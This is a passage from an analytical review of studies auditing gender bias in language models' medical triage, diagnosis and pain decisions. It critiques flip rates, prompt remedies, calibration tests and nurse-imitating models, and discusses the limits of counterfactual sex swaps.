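*Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* makes the strongest claim in its title of any of these studies. GPT-4o listed the ten most likely diagnoses for each version of the 50 heart patients' notes, and the researchers compared how high it ranked the correct one. They ran each version 100 times, which handles random variation well because a difference between versions has to stand out from the spread between runs.

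The patient's sex made a significant difference in 11 of the 50 notes. GPT-4o ranked the correct diagnosis lower for the woman in eight and higher in three. If each of the 11 notes were equally likely to favour either sex, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The patient's sex clearly affects GPT-4o's rankings in some notes, but the split is weak evidence that the model diagnoses women's heart disease less accurately in general. Averaging the difference within each note and testing all 50 averages would be a better check.

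One of the eight is coronary artery disease, the abstract's first example, but its average rank was nearly the same for the woman (3.06) and the man (3.03). The largest gap was for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, which ranked 9.11 on average for the woman and 6.23 for the man. These aneurysms are several times more common in men, so some difference may be reasonable, though a doctor who never considers one in a woman could miss it. The three notes in which the woman did better were all about blood clots in the veins or lungs. The pattern may therefore reflect which diseases GPT-4o associates with each sex more than a general disadvantage for women.

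The researchers also looked for diagnoses of anxiety or panic in those 11 notes. GPT-4o ranked them higher for the woman in four notes and never significantly higher for the man. This fits a well-known stereotype, but the evidence is only four notes, and the researchers did not check the 39 notes outside the 11.

McCalla and colleagues found a larger effect. Ten configurations from five model families diagnosed anorexia less often in women than in matched men (odds ratio 0.43, 95% interval 0.37 to 0.49), whereas doctors have historically underdiagnosed it in men. The models diagnosed anorexia in 23.6% of the ambiguous cases on average, which together with the odds ratio suggests rates of roughly 16% for women and 31% for men.

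The answer format contributes to this gap. Each model had to choose one diagnosis, so a patient who was not diagnosed with anorexia was diagnosed with something else, such as depression. Suppose a model rates both conditions as likely in both patients, but ranks depression slightly higher for the woman and anorexia slightly higher for the man. It would then diagnose her with depression and him with anorexia. If it could list two diagnoses, both patients would get the same two in a different order, and a clinician would probably investigate both.

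Half of the 1,152 vignettes described anorexia explicitly, and the models diagnosed it in nearly 100% of them, so gender could make a difference only in the other half. Those 576 vignettes used vaguer language, such as "reduced appetite" instead of skipping most meals. They describe much the same eating problem in three writing styles, with different combinations of gender, race, age and social background. The narrow confidence interval therefore shows how consistently the models responded to these descriptions, not how they would respond to many different patients.

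In February 2026, Tsintsiper and colleagues reported on a much wider range of cases, but their result is harder to interpret. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model on 50 clinician-written vignettes. The diagnosis lists for the woman and the man differed in 58% to 78% of pairs, but most of each list was the same. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o-mini's lists had an average overlap of 0.76 (shared diagnoses divided by all the different diagnoses on the two lists), or a little over four shared diagnoses out of five.

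At the highest temperature, its overlap fell to 0.50, or between three and four shared diagnoses. The patients and the swap were the same at both temperatures, so the extra disagreement comes from sampling, and some of the disagreement at the lower temperature may too. Overlap also doesn't show which patient, if either, is worse off, because a different fifth diagnosis isn't necessarily a disadvantage.

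In the same study, the models had to guess the sex of patients in neutral vignettes. All four labelled every psychiatric patient female and every cardiology patient male. These results are less general than they sound, because the 50 vignettes covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one or two.

### What explains the disagreement

The table compares the six audits. "Runs" means how often the auditors submitted the same text to a model.

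| Audit | Cases | Answer | Runs and check on noise | Result on sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain treatment | 6 and 50 | Pain rating, opioid decision | 3 or 5 per text, noise floor for every configuration | No detectable difference |
| *EQUITRIAGE* | 9,346 pairs | ESI level | 1, with a repeat test of one model | Two of five models lean against women, one slightly against men |
| Lee and colleagues | 190, apparently fewer for four models | ESI level | No repeats reported | Three of seven models rate women as more urgent |
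| Heart patients' notes | 50 | Rank of the correct diagnosis | 100 per text | Worse for women in 8 notes, better in 3 |
| Eating disorders | One problem in three styles | One diagnosis | 1 per configuration | Anorexia less often diagnosed in women |
| Clinician-written vignettes | 50 | Five diagnoses | 10, without a same-sex comparison | Lists often differ, with no direction |

Case mix is the explanation with the clearest evidence, because the eating disorder study varied the cases while keeping the models the same, and found an effect of gender only in the ambiguous cases. On the Q-Pain cases, differences between cases explained 79% to 99% of the variation in the models' pain ratings, so other patient characteristics could explain little of it. *EQUITRIAGE* included many kinds of patient at every level of urgency, and the gender lean was several times stronger in chest pain than in psychiatric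 complaints. An audit with only psychiatric patients might have found no lean in the same models.

Results also depend on the type of answer being compared. Lee and colleagues found no significant effect of sex on GPT-4o's triage levels, while the same model ranked diagnoses differently in 11 of the 50 heart patients' notes. These results are compatible, because a model can change its ranking of diagnoses without changing the level of urgency. The reverse happened in Wong's headache case, where Claude named the same disease for the young woman and man but recommended the emergency room only for the man. Coarse scales can also hide an effect. In the first part of the pain audit, each model used only two to four different pain ratings across all its answers, so a small effect would rarely have changed the rating.

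Differences in wording may explain some results that favour groups doctors have tended to disadvantage. Lee and colleagues state race and sex as labels, and suspect safety training has taught models to favour some groups. The pain audit gives this idea limited support. When the prompt stated race, 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients', compared with 12 of 17 when only the name conveyed race. The typical difference was a few hundredths of a point. It is less clear whether stating sex has the same effect, because the Q-Pain prompts with names still contain "he" or "she".

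In an October 2026 audit that Young and Matthews cite, Aljohani and colleagues tested how ten open models, including versions of Qwen2.5, MedGemma and gpt-oss, assigned triage levels to children. Each pair of cases differed in one demographic, socioeconomic or system-related detail. Changing one detail at a time separates the effects of sex and race, unlike the comparison Lee and colleagues highlight between Native Hawaiian women and White men, which changes both.

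Noise can explain an unknown share of the differing lists in the 50 clinician-written vignettes, but it can hardly explain DeepSeek's 91 to 10 split in chest pain. Yang and colleagues' null result for gender does not contradict a one-directional pattern like DeepSeek's, because their comparison with paraphrases measured how much the output changed, not in which direction.

Many answers about a few patients can make a result look more general than it is. The eating disorder study has 11,520 answers and the heart study has 10,000, but the heart study covers more patients, with 50. The heart study has far fewer patients than *EQUITRIAGE*, so it provides less evidence about which groups of patients a model treats differently.

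The contradiction between the two triage audits remains unexplained. They used the same hospital and triage scale, but had no model in common and differed in names, prompts and patient selection. The models may lean in different directions, or the same model might lean one way when given a name and the other way when given a stated race. Running DeepSeek-V3.1 on Lee and colleagues' patients, and Claude 3 Haiku on a sample of the *EQUITRIAGE* pairs, would show whether the direction depends on the model or the method.

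These audits tested particular model versions, many of them small or already old. Even the pain audit, which includes an open model from October 2026, tested only GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of the audits covers the strongest models available in December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

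## Can flip rates show that a change of prompt has reduced bias?

A hospital that finds a commercial model is biased against women can rarely retrain it, but can change the instructions or remove details from the text. Young and Matthews tried three such remedies on the five models in their triage audit, using the same patients as at baseline.

The fairness instruction describes the nurse as "committed to equitable care" and tells the model to base its decision only on clinical signs and not let age, gender, race or name influence it. The step-by-step prompt has the model identify the complaint, assess the vital signs and consider what resources the patient will need before giving a level. Blinding keeps the baseline prompt but deletes the patient's name, age and gender.

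### Weighted kappa and the results

A remedy is of little use if it makes the ratings worse, so Young and Matthews also measured each model's agreement with the hospital's nurses. They used weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here i is the nurse's level and j is the model's. O is the share of patients with that combination of levels, and E is the share expected if someone shuffled the model's answers at random among the patients. A disagreement of one level has a weight of 1, two levels a weight of 4, and three levels a weight of 9. As with ordinary kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. At baseline, Gemini matched the nurse exactly for only 44.3% of patients but came within one level for 92.7%, and its kappa was 0.598. The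 nurses may be biased too, so a lower kappa means less agreement with them and not necessarily worse triage.

The net shifts in the table are approximate. As before, a positive figure means that the model rated women less urgent on balance.

| Model | Prompt | Flip rate | F/M ratio | Net shift | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Baseline | 11.7% | 1.34 | +1.7% | 0.598 |
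| | Fairness instruction | 11.7% | 1.10 | +0.6% | 0.601 |
| | Step by step | 11.6% | 1.00 | 0.0% | 0.006 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Baseline | 12.0% | 2.15 | +4.4% | 0.535 |
| | Fairness instruction | 11.3% | 2.12 | +4.1% | 0.510 |
| | Step by step | 57.5% | 1.35 | +8.6% | 0.359 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | Baseline | 9.9% | 1.11 | +0.5% | 0.458 |
| | Fairness instruction | 38.1% | 0.80 | −4.2% | 0.417 |
| | Step by step | 46.9% | 0.86 | −3.5% | 0.268 |
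| Mistral-Small-3.2 | Baseline | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5% | 0.496 |
| | Fairness instruction | 34.3% | 1.05 | +0.8% | 0.431 |
| | Step by step | 46.9% | 1.04 | +0.9% | 0.366 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | Baseline | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8% | 0.436 |
| | Fairness instruction | 48.9% | 0.96 | −1.0% | 0.372 |
| | Step by step | 63.9% | 0.90 | −3.4% | −0.017 |

### When nearly every patient gets the same level

With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini's flips split evenly between women and men, but this F/M ratio alone doesn't show that the prompt removed its bias. Gemini also put 93% of patients at level 1, the most urgent. If a model gives everyone level 1, no pair can flip, and its kappa is exactly zero because shuffling identical answers doesn't change how often they agree with the reference answers. Gemini's kappa was 0.006.

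Gemini's flip rate hardly changed, from 11.7% to 11.6%, but this is a coincidence. If 7% of answers differ from level 1 and are spread randomly across patients, about 13% of pairs flip (2 × 0.07 × 0.93), which is close to Gemini's rate. Its few departures from level 1 therefore look almost random. Young and Matthews recognise that the flip rate is uninformative here.

They suggest that a model forced to list risk factors treats each one as a reason for more urgency. Their program could also have misread the replies, though this is speculation. The prompt numbers its steps from 1, so if the replies did the same and the program took the first number it found, it would record level 1 for almost everyone. Reading a few dozen of the saved replies would show whether this happened.

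### When the ratio falls but the gap grows

Measured by the difference in counts, DeepSeek's bias got worse with step-by-step reasoning, even though its F/M ratio improved from 2.15 to 1.35. Flips rose to about 3,087 against the woman and 2,287 against the man, so the difference roughly doubled, from 410 pairs to 800.

The ratio fell because DeepSeek made more than 4,000 additional flips, and these split more evenly than the original ones. Many of them may be noise. The demographic parity difference also grew, from 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points. No other combination of model and prompt exceeded the 5-point limit that Young and Matthews set.

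In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026), Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues reached a more favourable view of step-by-step prompts. They gave three models 286 published radiology cases, varied the patient's race and sex, and compared how often the diagnosis was correct. With a basic prompt, they found ten significant differences between groups. They found four when they told the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and none when they told it to reason step by step. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the prompts.

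These counts are weak evidence that the prompt reduced bias. Horiuchi and colleagues made 288 comparisons without correcting for their number and found 14 significant differences, about as many as would be expected by chance. A difference can also lose significance without getting much smaller. For White patients, Gemini 2.5 Flash's odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.16 times as high for women as for men with the repeated diagnosis (p = 0.02), and 0.89 times as high with step-by-step reasoning (p = 0.08). The second gap favours men and is nearly as large, but it isn't counted as a difference.

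### Why a fairness instruction can raise the flip rate

The fairness instruction nearly tripled Mistral's flip rate, from 12.7% to 34.3%, and nearly quadrupled GPT-4.1-Nano's. Young and Matthews conclude that the instruction made both models more sensitive to gender, perhaps by drawing attention to it.

Adding a sentence to a prompt can make models bring up demographics more often. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (Mardian and Liu, 2026) tested 47 models on medical questions with one added sentence about equity. The share of answers that brought up a demographic detail missing from the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. A neutral sentence of similar length had far less effect, so the extra words alone don't explain the rise. But the equity sentences told models to consider disparities between groups, so the triage instruction,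 which tells models to disregard demographics, may not have the same effect.

Mistral's additional flips could equally well be random variation. They split almost evenly, about 1,073 against women and 946 against men, as would happen with either random variation or responses to gender that cancel out. Submitting identical texts twice with the fairness instruction would help distinguish the two, but Young and Matthews did no repeat runs with that prompt.

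A noise floor measured with the old prompt can't stand in for one measured with the new prompt. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured noise on several decisions by running 16 invented cases ten times each. One model, identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its answer in 2.2% of comparisons about intensive care but in 17.9% of those about caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for the second decision, which the researchers suspect added to the disagreement.

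The triage prompts have a similar weakness. The baseline prompt defines level 1 as the most urgent and level 5 as the least, but the fairness and step-by-step prompts leave this out. The models can probably use the scale correctly without the definition, but omitting it could still make their answers less stable. The comparison therefore tests all the changes to the prompt together, not just the fairness instruction.

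With the fairness instruction, GPT-4.1-Nano's ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 1.11 to 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.85. Noise would have pulled the ratio towards 1, not past it. About 1,583 flips went against women and 1,978 against men, a lean almost as large as DeepSeek's at baseline but in the other direction. The instruction seems to have turned a model with no clear lean into one that disadvantages men. Young and Matthews discuss the rise in the model's flip rate but not this change of direction.

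Gemini had the best result, but its flip rate did not show it. The instruction cut Gemini's net shift from about 1.7% to 0.6%, while the flip rate stayed at 11.7% and kappa barely changed. Models also respond differently to such instructions outside medicine. In *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for people in India, asking for a fair and unbiased response usually reduced demographic differences but increased them in some models.

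### What blinding costs

The two texts in a blinded pair are identical, so any flips between them are noise. An F/M ratio near 1 on these pairs is therefore not evidence that blinding worked. Gemini's blinded ratio of 1.22 is no cause for concern, since it comes from only about 47 flips.

A useful measure of blinding is how much agreement the model loses. Kappa fell by 0.014 for Gemini, about 0.04 for Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano, 0.089 for DeepSeek and 0.228 for Nemotron. Young and Matthews had decided to count a remedy as successful if it lowered the flip rate or brought the ratio closer to 1, as long as kappa fell by no more than 0.05. By that rule, blinding fails for DeepSeek even though it removes the lean, while the fairness instruction passes despite moving the ratio only from 2.15 to 2.12.

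Some of the lost agreement probably comes from deleting the patient's age. Young and Matthews also tested Gemini and DeepSeek with the name and gender removed but the age kept, which could show how much of the loss came from deleting the age. They report flip rates and ratios for this test but not kappa, which they could calculate from the answers they already have.

### Does age carry the remaining bias?

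In this age-preserving test, DeepSeek had a flip rate of 12.9% and an F/M ratio of 1.25. When age was also removed, the ratio fell to 1.00. Young and Matthews conclude that the bias remaining after name and gender are removed comes from age, alone or combined with the clinical details.

Age can't give DeepSeek a basis for favouring one person in a matched pair. Keisha and DeShawn are both 59, so without their names and genders their descriptions are identical, and DeepSeek has no basis for favouring either.

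The 1.25 comes from a different comparison, in which Young and Matthews compared DeepSeek's one new answer per patient with the answer to the original vignette. For Keisha, they compared "Keisha, 59-year-old female" with a 59-year-old of unstated gender. They don't explain how they calculated an F/M ratio when one text has no gender. They probably counted the new text as the opposite gender, as they seem to have done when they changed only the name.

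If so, the ratio measures the bias in the original answers. Let f, m and n be DeepSeek's average level for the same patients when the text describes a woman, a man or neither. The comparison gives f − n for patients who were originally women and n − m for those who were originally men. With equal numbers of each, the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(f-n)+\tfrac{1}{2}(n-m)=\tfrac{1}{2}(f-m)$$

The blinded answer, n, cancels out, leaving half the gap between women and men in the unblinded text. DeepSeek's net shift in the full swap was about 4.4%, so this test should show about 2.2% even if blinding removes the bias completely. The published figures give 1.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 2.2%. The expected 2.2% is at the upper edge of that interval, and a slightly unequal mix of women and men could explain some of the shortfall. This explanation is an inference, but it accounts for a ratio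 above 1 without any bias left in the blinded text.

The figure of 1.25 comes from comparing a blinded text with an unblinded one, and 1.00 comes from comparing two blinded texts, so the fall is not the effect of removing age.

Age could still affect how strongly DeepSeek responds to gender. To test this, an auditor could delete the age from both members of each pair but keep the names and genders. If the net shift then fell well below 4.4%, DeepSeek's lean would depend partly on the stated age.

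Neither blinding test can rule out clues to gender in the medication list, as Young and Matthews suggest. Both members of a pair have the same list, so a contraceptive pill could reveal that a patient is a woman without causing a flip.

### What a sound before-and-after test would report

The most useful figure is the change in net shift, calculated patient by patient. For each pair, let d be +1 if the model rates the woman less urgent, −1 if it rates the man less urgent and 0 if the levels match. Then

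$$\text{change in net shift}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(d_i^{\text{new}}-d_i^{\text{old}}\right)$$

The auditor can get a confidence interval by resampling patients, keeping all four answers about each patient together. The published totals don't allow this, so the intervals below treat the old and new results as independent and are only approximate.

| Change of prompt | Net shift before and after | Change (95% interval), percentage points | Change in kappa |
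|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, step by step | +4.4% to +8.6% | +4.2 (+2.5 to +5.9) | −0.176 |
| DeepSeek, fairness instruction | +4.4% to +4.1% | −0.3 (−1.3 to +0.7) | −0.025 |
| Gemini, fairness instruction | +1.7% to +0.6% | −1.1 (−2.1 to −0.2) | +0.003 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano, fairness instruction | +0.5% to −4.2% | −4.7 (−6.2 to −3.4) | −0.041 |
| Mistral, fairness instruction | −0.5% to +0.8% | +1.4 (0.0 to +2.8) | −0.065 |

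In their pain audit, Young and Matthews used this kind of case-by-case subtraction to compare models with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated pain 0.35 to 0.38 points higher on the ten-point scale across all patients. When names conveyed the patient's identity, the gap between its ratings for Black and White men shifted by 0.213 points, the only shift in a gap between patients that remained significant after correction. But the gaps for Hispanic men, Asian men and Asian women shifted by a similar amount in the same direction. Young and Matthews point out that this happens when the ratings for the White man, with whom they compared everyone else, change. An auditor should therefore report the average levels for women and men before and after the change. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a gap closed because the model rated women as more urgent or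 men as less urgent.

The auditor also needs a noise floor for each prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running every condition several times on the same cases, in random order, and using a signed test such as McNemar's to test the direction of the flips. In their pilot, they had to discard two apparent demographic effects because the prompt for the comparison patients contained extra text. A third prompt, with a neutral sentence as long as the fairness instruction, would help separate the effect of the instruction from that of any added text.

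Noise also determines how many patients the test needs. With flip rates like Gemini's, detecting a change of 2 percentage points in the net shift with 80% power takes about 4,600 pairs. For DeepSeek with step-by-step reasoning, it takes about 13,600, more than the audit had. Averaging several runs of each text would reduce the number of pairs needed.

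## What does a flip say about the care of real patients?

When DeepSeek puts a woman with chest pain at level 3 and the matched man at level 2, the woman is worse off only if level 2 is the right level, the triage nurse accepts the model's suggestion, and the longer wait affects her health. The effect on a whole hospital also depends on how many such women arrive there.

The share of women harmed is the rate at which the model rates them less urgent, multiplied by the chances that the lower rating is wrong, that nurses accept it, and that the delay does lasting harm. Only the first figure comes from an audit, in which DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 of about 1,170 chest pain pairs, or 78 in 1,000. The other three are guesses. If the man's level is right in 70% of those 91 pairs, nurses accept the lower rating half the time, and one delay in 50 does lasting harm, then about one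 woman in 1,800 with chest pain would be harmed. If the guesses are instead 30%, one in ten and one in 200, the result is about one in 85,000.

An auditor needs a reference to decide which of two answers is wrong, and every available reference has faults. In their Bordeaux study of human triage, *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases* (2025), Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues point out that triage has no gold standard. A patient's later outcome is some guide, but it doesn't show what the nurse could have known at the time. *EQUITRIAGE* has the original nurse's rating, but if nurses underrate the urgency of women's cases, a model that repeats their mistake will look correct. In the pain audit, Young and Matthews warn that the reference answer is not a standard of care.

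The nurse's rating is most informative for patients at level 1, the most urgent level, because whenever a pair flips, the less urgent answer is further from the nurse's. Gemini's 75 to 37 split in this group means that its answer for the woman was the one further from the nurse's rating twice as often as its answer for the man. But Gemini also put 78% of all level 1 patients at level 2, an error that affects both sexes and is far more common than either kind of flip.

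A model can also give women and men equally bad recommendations. In the pain audit, Llama 3.2 3B showed no detectable difference between women and men, but its answers fully agreed with the reference answer only about 5% of the time because it recommended the high dose to nearly everyone.

Neither audit tested whether clinicians would follow the model. Young and Matthews recommend that a clinician confirm every rating at level 1 or 2. This would catch some patients whom the model rates too urgent but would miss the woman in the opening example, whom the model put at level 3. Their proposal to record each of the model's suggestions beside the nurse's final decision is more useful, since it would show how often nurses overrule the model and for which patients.

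### What a nurse knows that the model doesn't

A nurse can see and question the patient, while the model has only the vignette. A nurse who saw Keisha's blood pressure of 211/10 would measure it again and could ask when the pain began.

Gender bias in a real encounter could be larger or smaller than in the vignettes. Extra information gives a model more to rely on besides gender, which could reduce the bias; in the eating disorder audit, gender mattered only when the symptoms were vague. But a real encounter also includes tone of voice, visible distress and the patient's own choice of words, and a nurse may interpret these differently in women and men. Bias in a bare text is therefore not necessarily a lower bound on bias in a real encounter, as Young and Matthews argue it is.

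The form of the text matters too. In their pain audit, Young and Matthews note that routine records rarely open with a phrase like "a 38-year-old Black woman". They also sent each case as a single request without the patient's medical record, whereas a hospital's software might supply years of notes.

### Reweighting the sample

Because *EQUITRIAGE* includes extra patients of the rarer kinds, its averages need reweighting before they describe a hospital. An auditor can calculate the rate separately for each kind of patient and weight it by how common that kind is:

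$$\text{hospital rate}=\sum_k w_k r_k$$

Here r is the flip rate or net shift among patients of kind k, and w is their share of the hospital's visits.

For Gemini, the flip rate was about 7.1% among level 1 patients and 12.7% among the rest. Reducing the weight of level 1 from 16.8% to 5.9%, its share at the hospital, raises the overall flip rate from 11.7% to about 12.4% and lowers the net shift from 1.7% to 1.6%.

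The mix of complaints could make a bigger difference. General medical complaints account for 40.6% of visits but only about an eighth of the sample. If DeepSeek's net shift for these patients were 2%, its overall net shift would fall from 4.4% in the sample to about 3.6% in the hospital. If it were 6%, the overall net shift would rise to about 4.9%. Both calculations assume that the average net shift for the other complaints is the same in the hospital as in the sample. A proper correction would use all 40 combinations of complaint and urgency.

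Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few common kinds of patient then dominate the result. If levels 2, 3 and 4 each make up about a quarter of the sample, matching the hospital's mix of levels would make the estimate from 9,346 pairs about as precise as one from 5,700. The reweighted estimate would still describe only one Boston teaching hospital, where 0.2% of visits were level 5, compared with 6.2% in the Bordeaux data.

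### How DeepSeek can pass a calibration test

Ratings are calibrated if they mean the same thing for women and men. To check this, Young and Matthews compared the share of women and men at each rating level who were admitted, were transferred or died. The table shows these shares for the two models that disfavor women.

| Level given by the model | DeepSeek, women | DeepSeek, men | Gemini, women | Gemini, men |
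|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 78% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 58% | 57% | 54% | 53% |
| 3 | 43% | 43% | 28% | 28% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% | 4% | 5% |

The calibration gap is the largest difference between women and men at any level. Before rounding, it is 1.3 percentage points for both models, well below the 3-point limit that Young and Matthews had set. Yet DeepSeek has an F/M ratio of 2.15.

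Both results can be true because moving a few women from one level to the next barely changes the average patient at either level. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are equally ill. A model puts 500 of the men at level 2, where the hospital admits 58%, and 500 at level 3, where it admits 43%. It does the same for the women, except that it moves 44 from level 2 to level 3, a net shift of 4.4%. If those 44 are as ill as other level 2 patients, the hospital will admit 44.2% of the women at level 3, only 1.2 points more than the men. To reach the 3-point limit, the model would have to move 125 of the 1,000 women, almost three times DeepSeek's net shift.

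The published gap may also be artificially small. Young and Matthews say they linked "each vignette" to the outcome of its source visit, and elsewhere they count the swapped copies as vignettes, but they never state whether this calculation included the copies. If it did, Keisha and DeShawn share one real patient's outcome. When DeepSeek gives both the same level, that outcome counts in both the women's and the men's totals, so only the 12% of pairs that flip can create a gap. A model that ignored gender would show no gap, even if the real women at level 3 needed admission far more often than the real men.

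The copies seem to have been included, but this is an inference from the published figures. Gemini put only 1.6% of patients at level 1, or about 150 of the originals. With about 75 real women and 75 real men, chance alone would typically separate their admission rates by around 6 points, but the published rates are both 84%. One close match could be luck, but all ten comparisons in the table are within 1.3 points.

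Young and Matthews compare their result to a theorem by Alexandra Chouldechova, under which calibration conflicts with equal error rates when an outcome is more common in one group. If they counted both copies of each patient, the outcome is equally common in women and men, so that conflict cannot arise. They are still right that a hospital that checked only calibration would miss DeepSeek's lean. Repeating the calculation on the original patients alone, with confidence intervals, would show how well calibrated the models are. Even then, admission is a doctor's decision, so if doctors admit women less readily than equally ill men, a model that underestimates women's need for admission may look well calibrated.

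Another common measure, equalized odds, checks whether a model recognises the same share of urgent cases among women as among men, and whether it raises false alarms equally often for both. *EQUITRIAGE* defines an urgent case as one the nurse put at level 1 or 2, so any bias in the nurses' ratings carries over to this measure.

### Do nurses lean as much?

A hospital considering a model needs to know how the model compares with its nurses. Since a nurse can't triage the same patient afresh as a woman and as a man, Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a language model to imitate nurses. They used 144,888 adult visits to Bordeaux University Hospital, excluding triage level 1 and sex-specific conditions. They trained the model, Mistral NeMo 12B, on half of the visits to predict the nurse's rating. A second model swapped the gender in the records of the other half, and the trained model rated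 both versions.

The imitator matched the nurse's exact level for about two thirds of patients. If it has learned the nurses' habits, its response to a swap estimates how they would respond. DeepSeek was not trained to imitate nurses in *EQUITRIAGE*, so its flips are evidence only about DeepSeek.

The headline result, that female versions were 2.1% more likely to get a less urgent rating, is the sum of two figures. When the researchers turned men into women, ratings became less urgent more often than they became more urgent, by 1.3 percentage points. When they turned women into men, ratings became more urgent more often than they became less urgent, by 0.8 points. Each pair belongs to only one of these groups, so adding the figures counts the tendency to rate women as less urgent twice. If every woman were rated less urgent than her male counterpart, the sum would be 200%.

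The net shift is a weighted average of the two figures. The counts in the study's appendix imply about 3,460 flips against the woman and 2,650 against the man in 72,444 pairs, a net shift of 1.1%. The average rating is consistent with this, at 0.011 of a level less urgent for the female versions. Guerra-Adames and colleagues use the 2.1% figure to project about 220,000 extra low ratings of women a year in France. Using 1.1% instead lowers the projection to about 115,000.

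They repeated the study with Boston records from the database used in *EQUITRIAGE*. The table shows both results on the same scale as those for DeepSeek and Gemini. The ratios and net shifts for the imitators are inferred from the published figures.

| Model | Flip rate | F/M ratio | Net shift against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of Bordeaux nurses | 8.4% | about 1.3 | about 1.1% |
| Imitator of Boston nurses | 28.2% | about 1.2 | about 2.2% |
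| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | about 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | about 4.4% |

DeepSeek has a larger net shift against women than either imitator, and Gemini falls between the two imitators. The flip rates don't measure human bias. The Boston imitator's 28.2% doesn't mean that nurses would change their minds about more than a quarter of patients, because many of its flips cancel out and may reflect the imitator's uncertainty. The net shifts are also only roughly comparable, because the Boston imitator was given passages from hospital discharge notes, and its patients were 60 years old on average.

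A model trained to imitate nurses can also learn a gender bias that no nurse has. Suppose women in Bordeaux looked less ill on arrival than men with the same written record, and nurses responded only to how ill patients looked. The model can't see the patients, so it would learn to associate "female" with lower urgency. Guerra-Adames and colleagues acknowledge that their records omit visible distress and tone of voice, and that the model may amplify or distort what it learned.

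Some of the lean could also come from the text Mistral NeMo was trained on before the triage records. To check, the researchers trained a smaller model on the Bordeaux records alone. Its lean, measured by the same sum of two figures, was about two thirds as large. That suggests most of the lean comes from the hospital's records, although the two models also differ in size, design and accuracy.

### Can sex be changed on its own?

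A more basic objection is that no one can change a person's sex and leave everything else the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, criticise research that treats sex as a trait whose effects an analyst can switch on or off separately. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to the competitive ones. A standard analysis holds the department constant and tests whether sex still affects admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the link between men and mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in that society. In a world without that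 link, "female" would mean something else, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of sex as it exists in our world.

They support this by comparing sex to earlobes. Rejecting applicants with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it wouldn't be discrimination in the same sense as rejecting women, because society doesn't treat people differently by earlobe. Sex discrimination is a distinct wrong because society does treat people differently by sex, and the analysis tries to remove that pattern of treatment. They believe that most interpretations of audit studies make the same mistake.

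They do not discuss medicine, but there the objection would be that sex affects how an illness develops, how the patient describes it, when she seeks help and what earlier doctors wrote down. DeShawn has the same complaint and record as Keisha, so his case isn't the one Keisha would have had if she were a man.

The reply is that the audit tests only how a reader responds to a label. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such experiments are possible. They agree, for example, that a researcher could easily tell a decision-maker that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and then observe the decision. They object to concluding from the result what Catholicism by itself does.

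A flip is therefore evidence that a model responds to the label "female" and whatever it associates with that label, though that response is sometimes legitimate. The objection is stronger when the flip rate is zero, because a model that ignores the label could still disadvantage women based on other information in their records.

### Bias that is already in the notes

The wording of clinical notes is one way this could happen. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) swapped the gender in real notes about 617 older people receiving care from a London local authority, then had four models summarise both versions. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences. Summaries by Google's Gemma focused more on men's physical and mental health, used more direct language about men and more often played down women's needs. Rickman argues that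 such differences could affect who receives services, because councils allocate care by need. The study did not measure whether they do.

Each pair in that study keeps the original social worker's wording. If the social worker described a woman as "managing well" but would have described a man with the same difficulties as "unable to cope", "managing well" appears in both versions. Llama 3 could then summarise both identically and still pass the bias on. The template in *EQUITRIAGE* leaves less room for biased wording, but it still includes the complaint as staff typed it at triage.

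In their pain audit, Young and Matthews cite work by Huang and colleagues showing that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews models' decisions. They also cite a triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues that used patients' outcomes as its reference. In that audit, stigmatising information caused a harmful shift, but patients' race, language and insurance did not. If staff write stigmatising things more often about women, a gender swap will miss the effect.

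A researcher could look for this in Rickman's notes, of which 361 were originally about women and 256 about men. They could remove the gender from every note and compare how a model rates the two groups' needs. A difference could reflect either the social workers' wording or real differences between the people. Telling these apart would require a second assessment of the same people by someone who had not read the notes.
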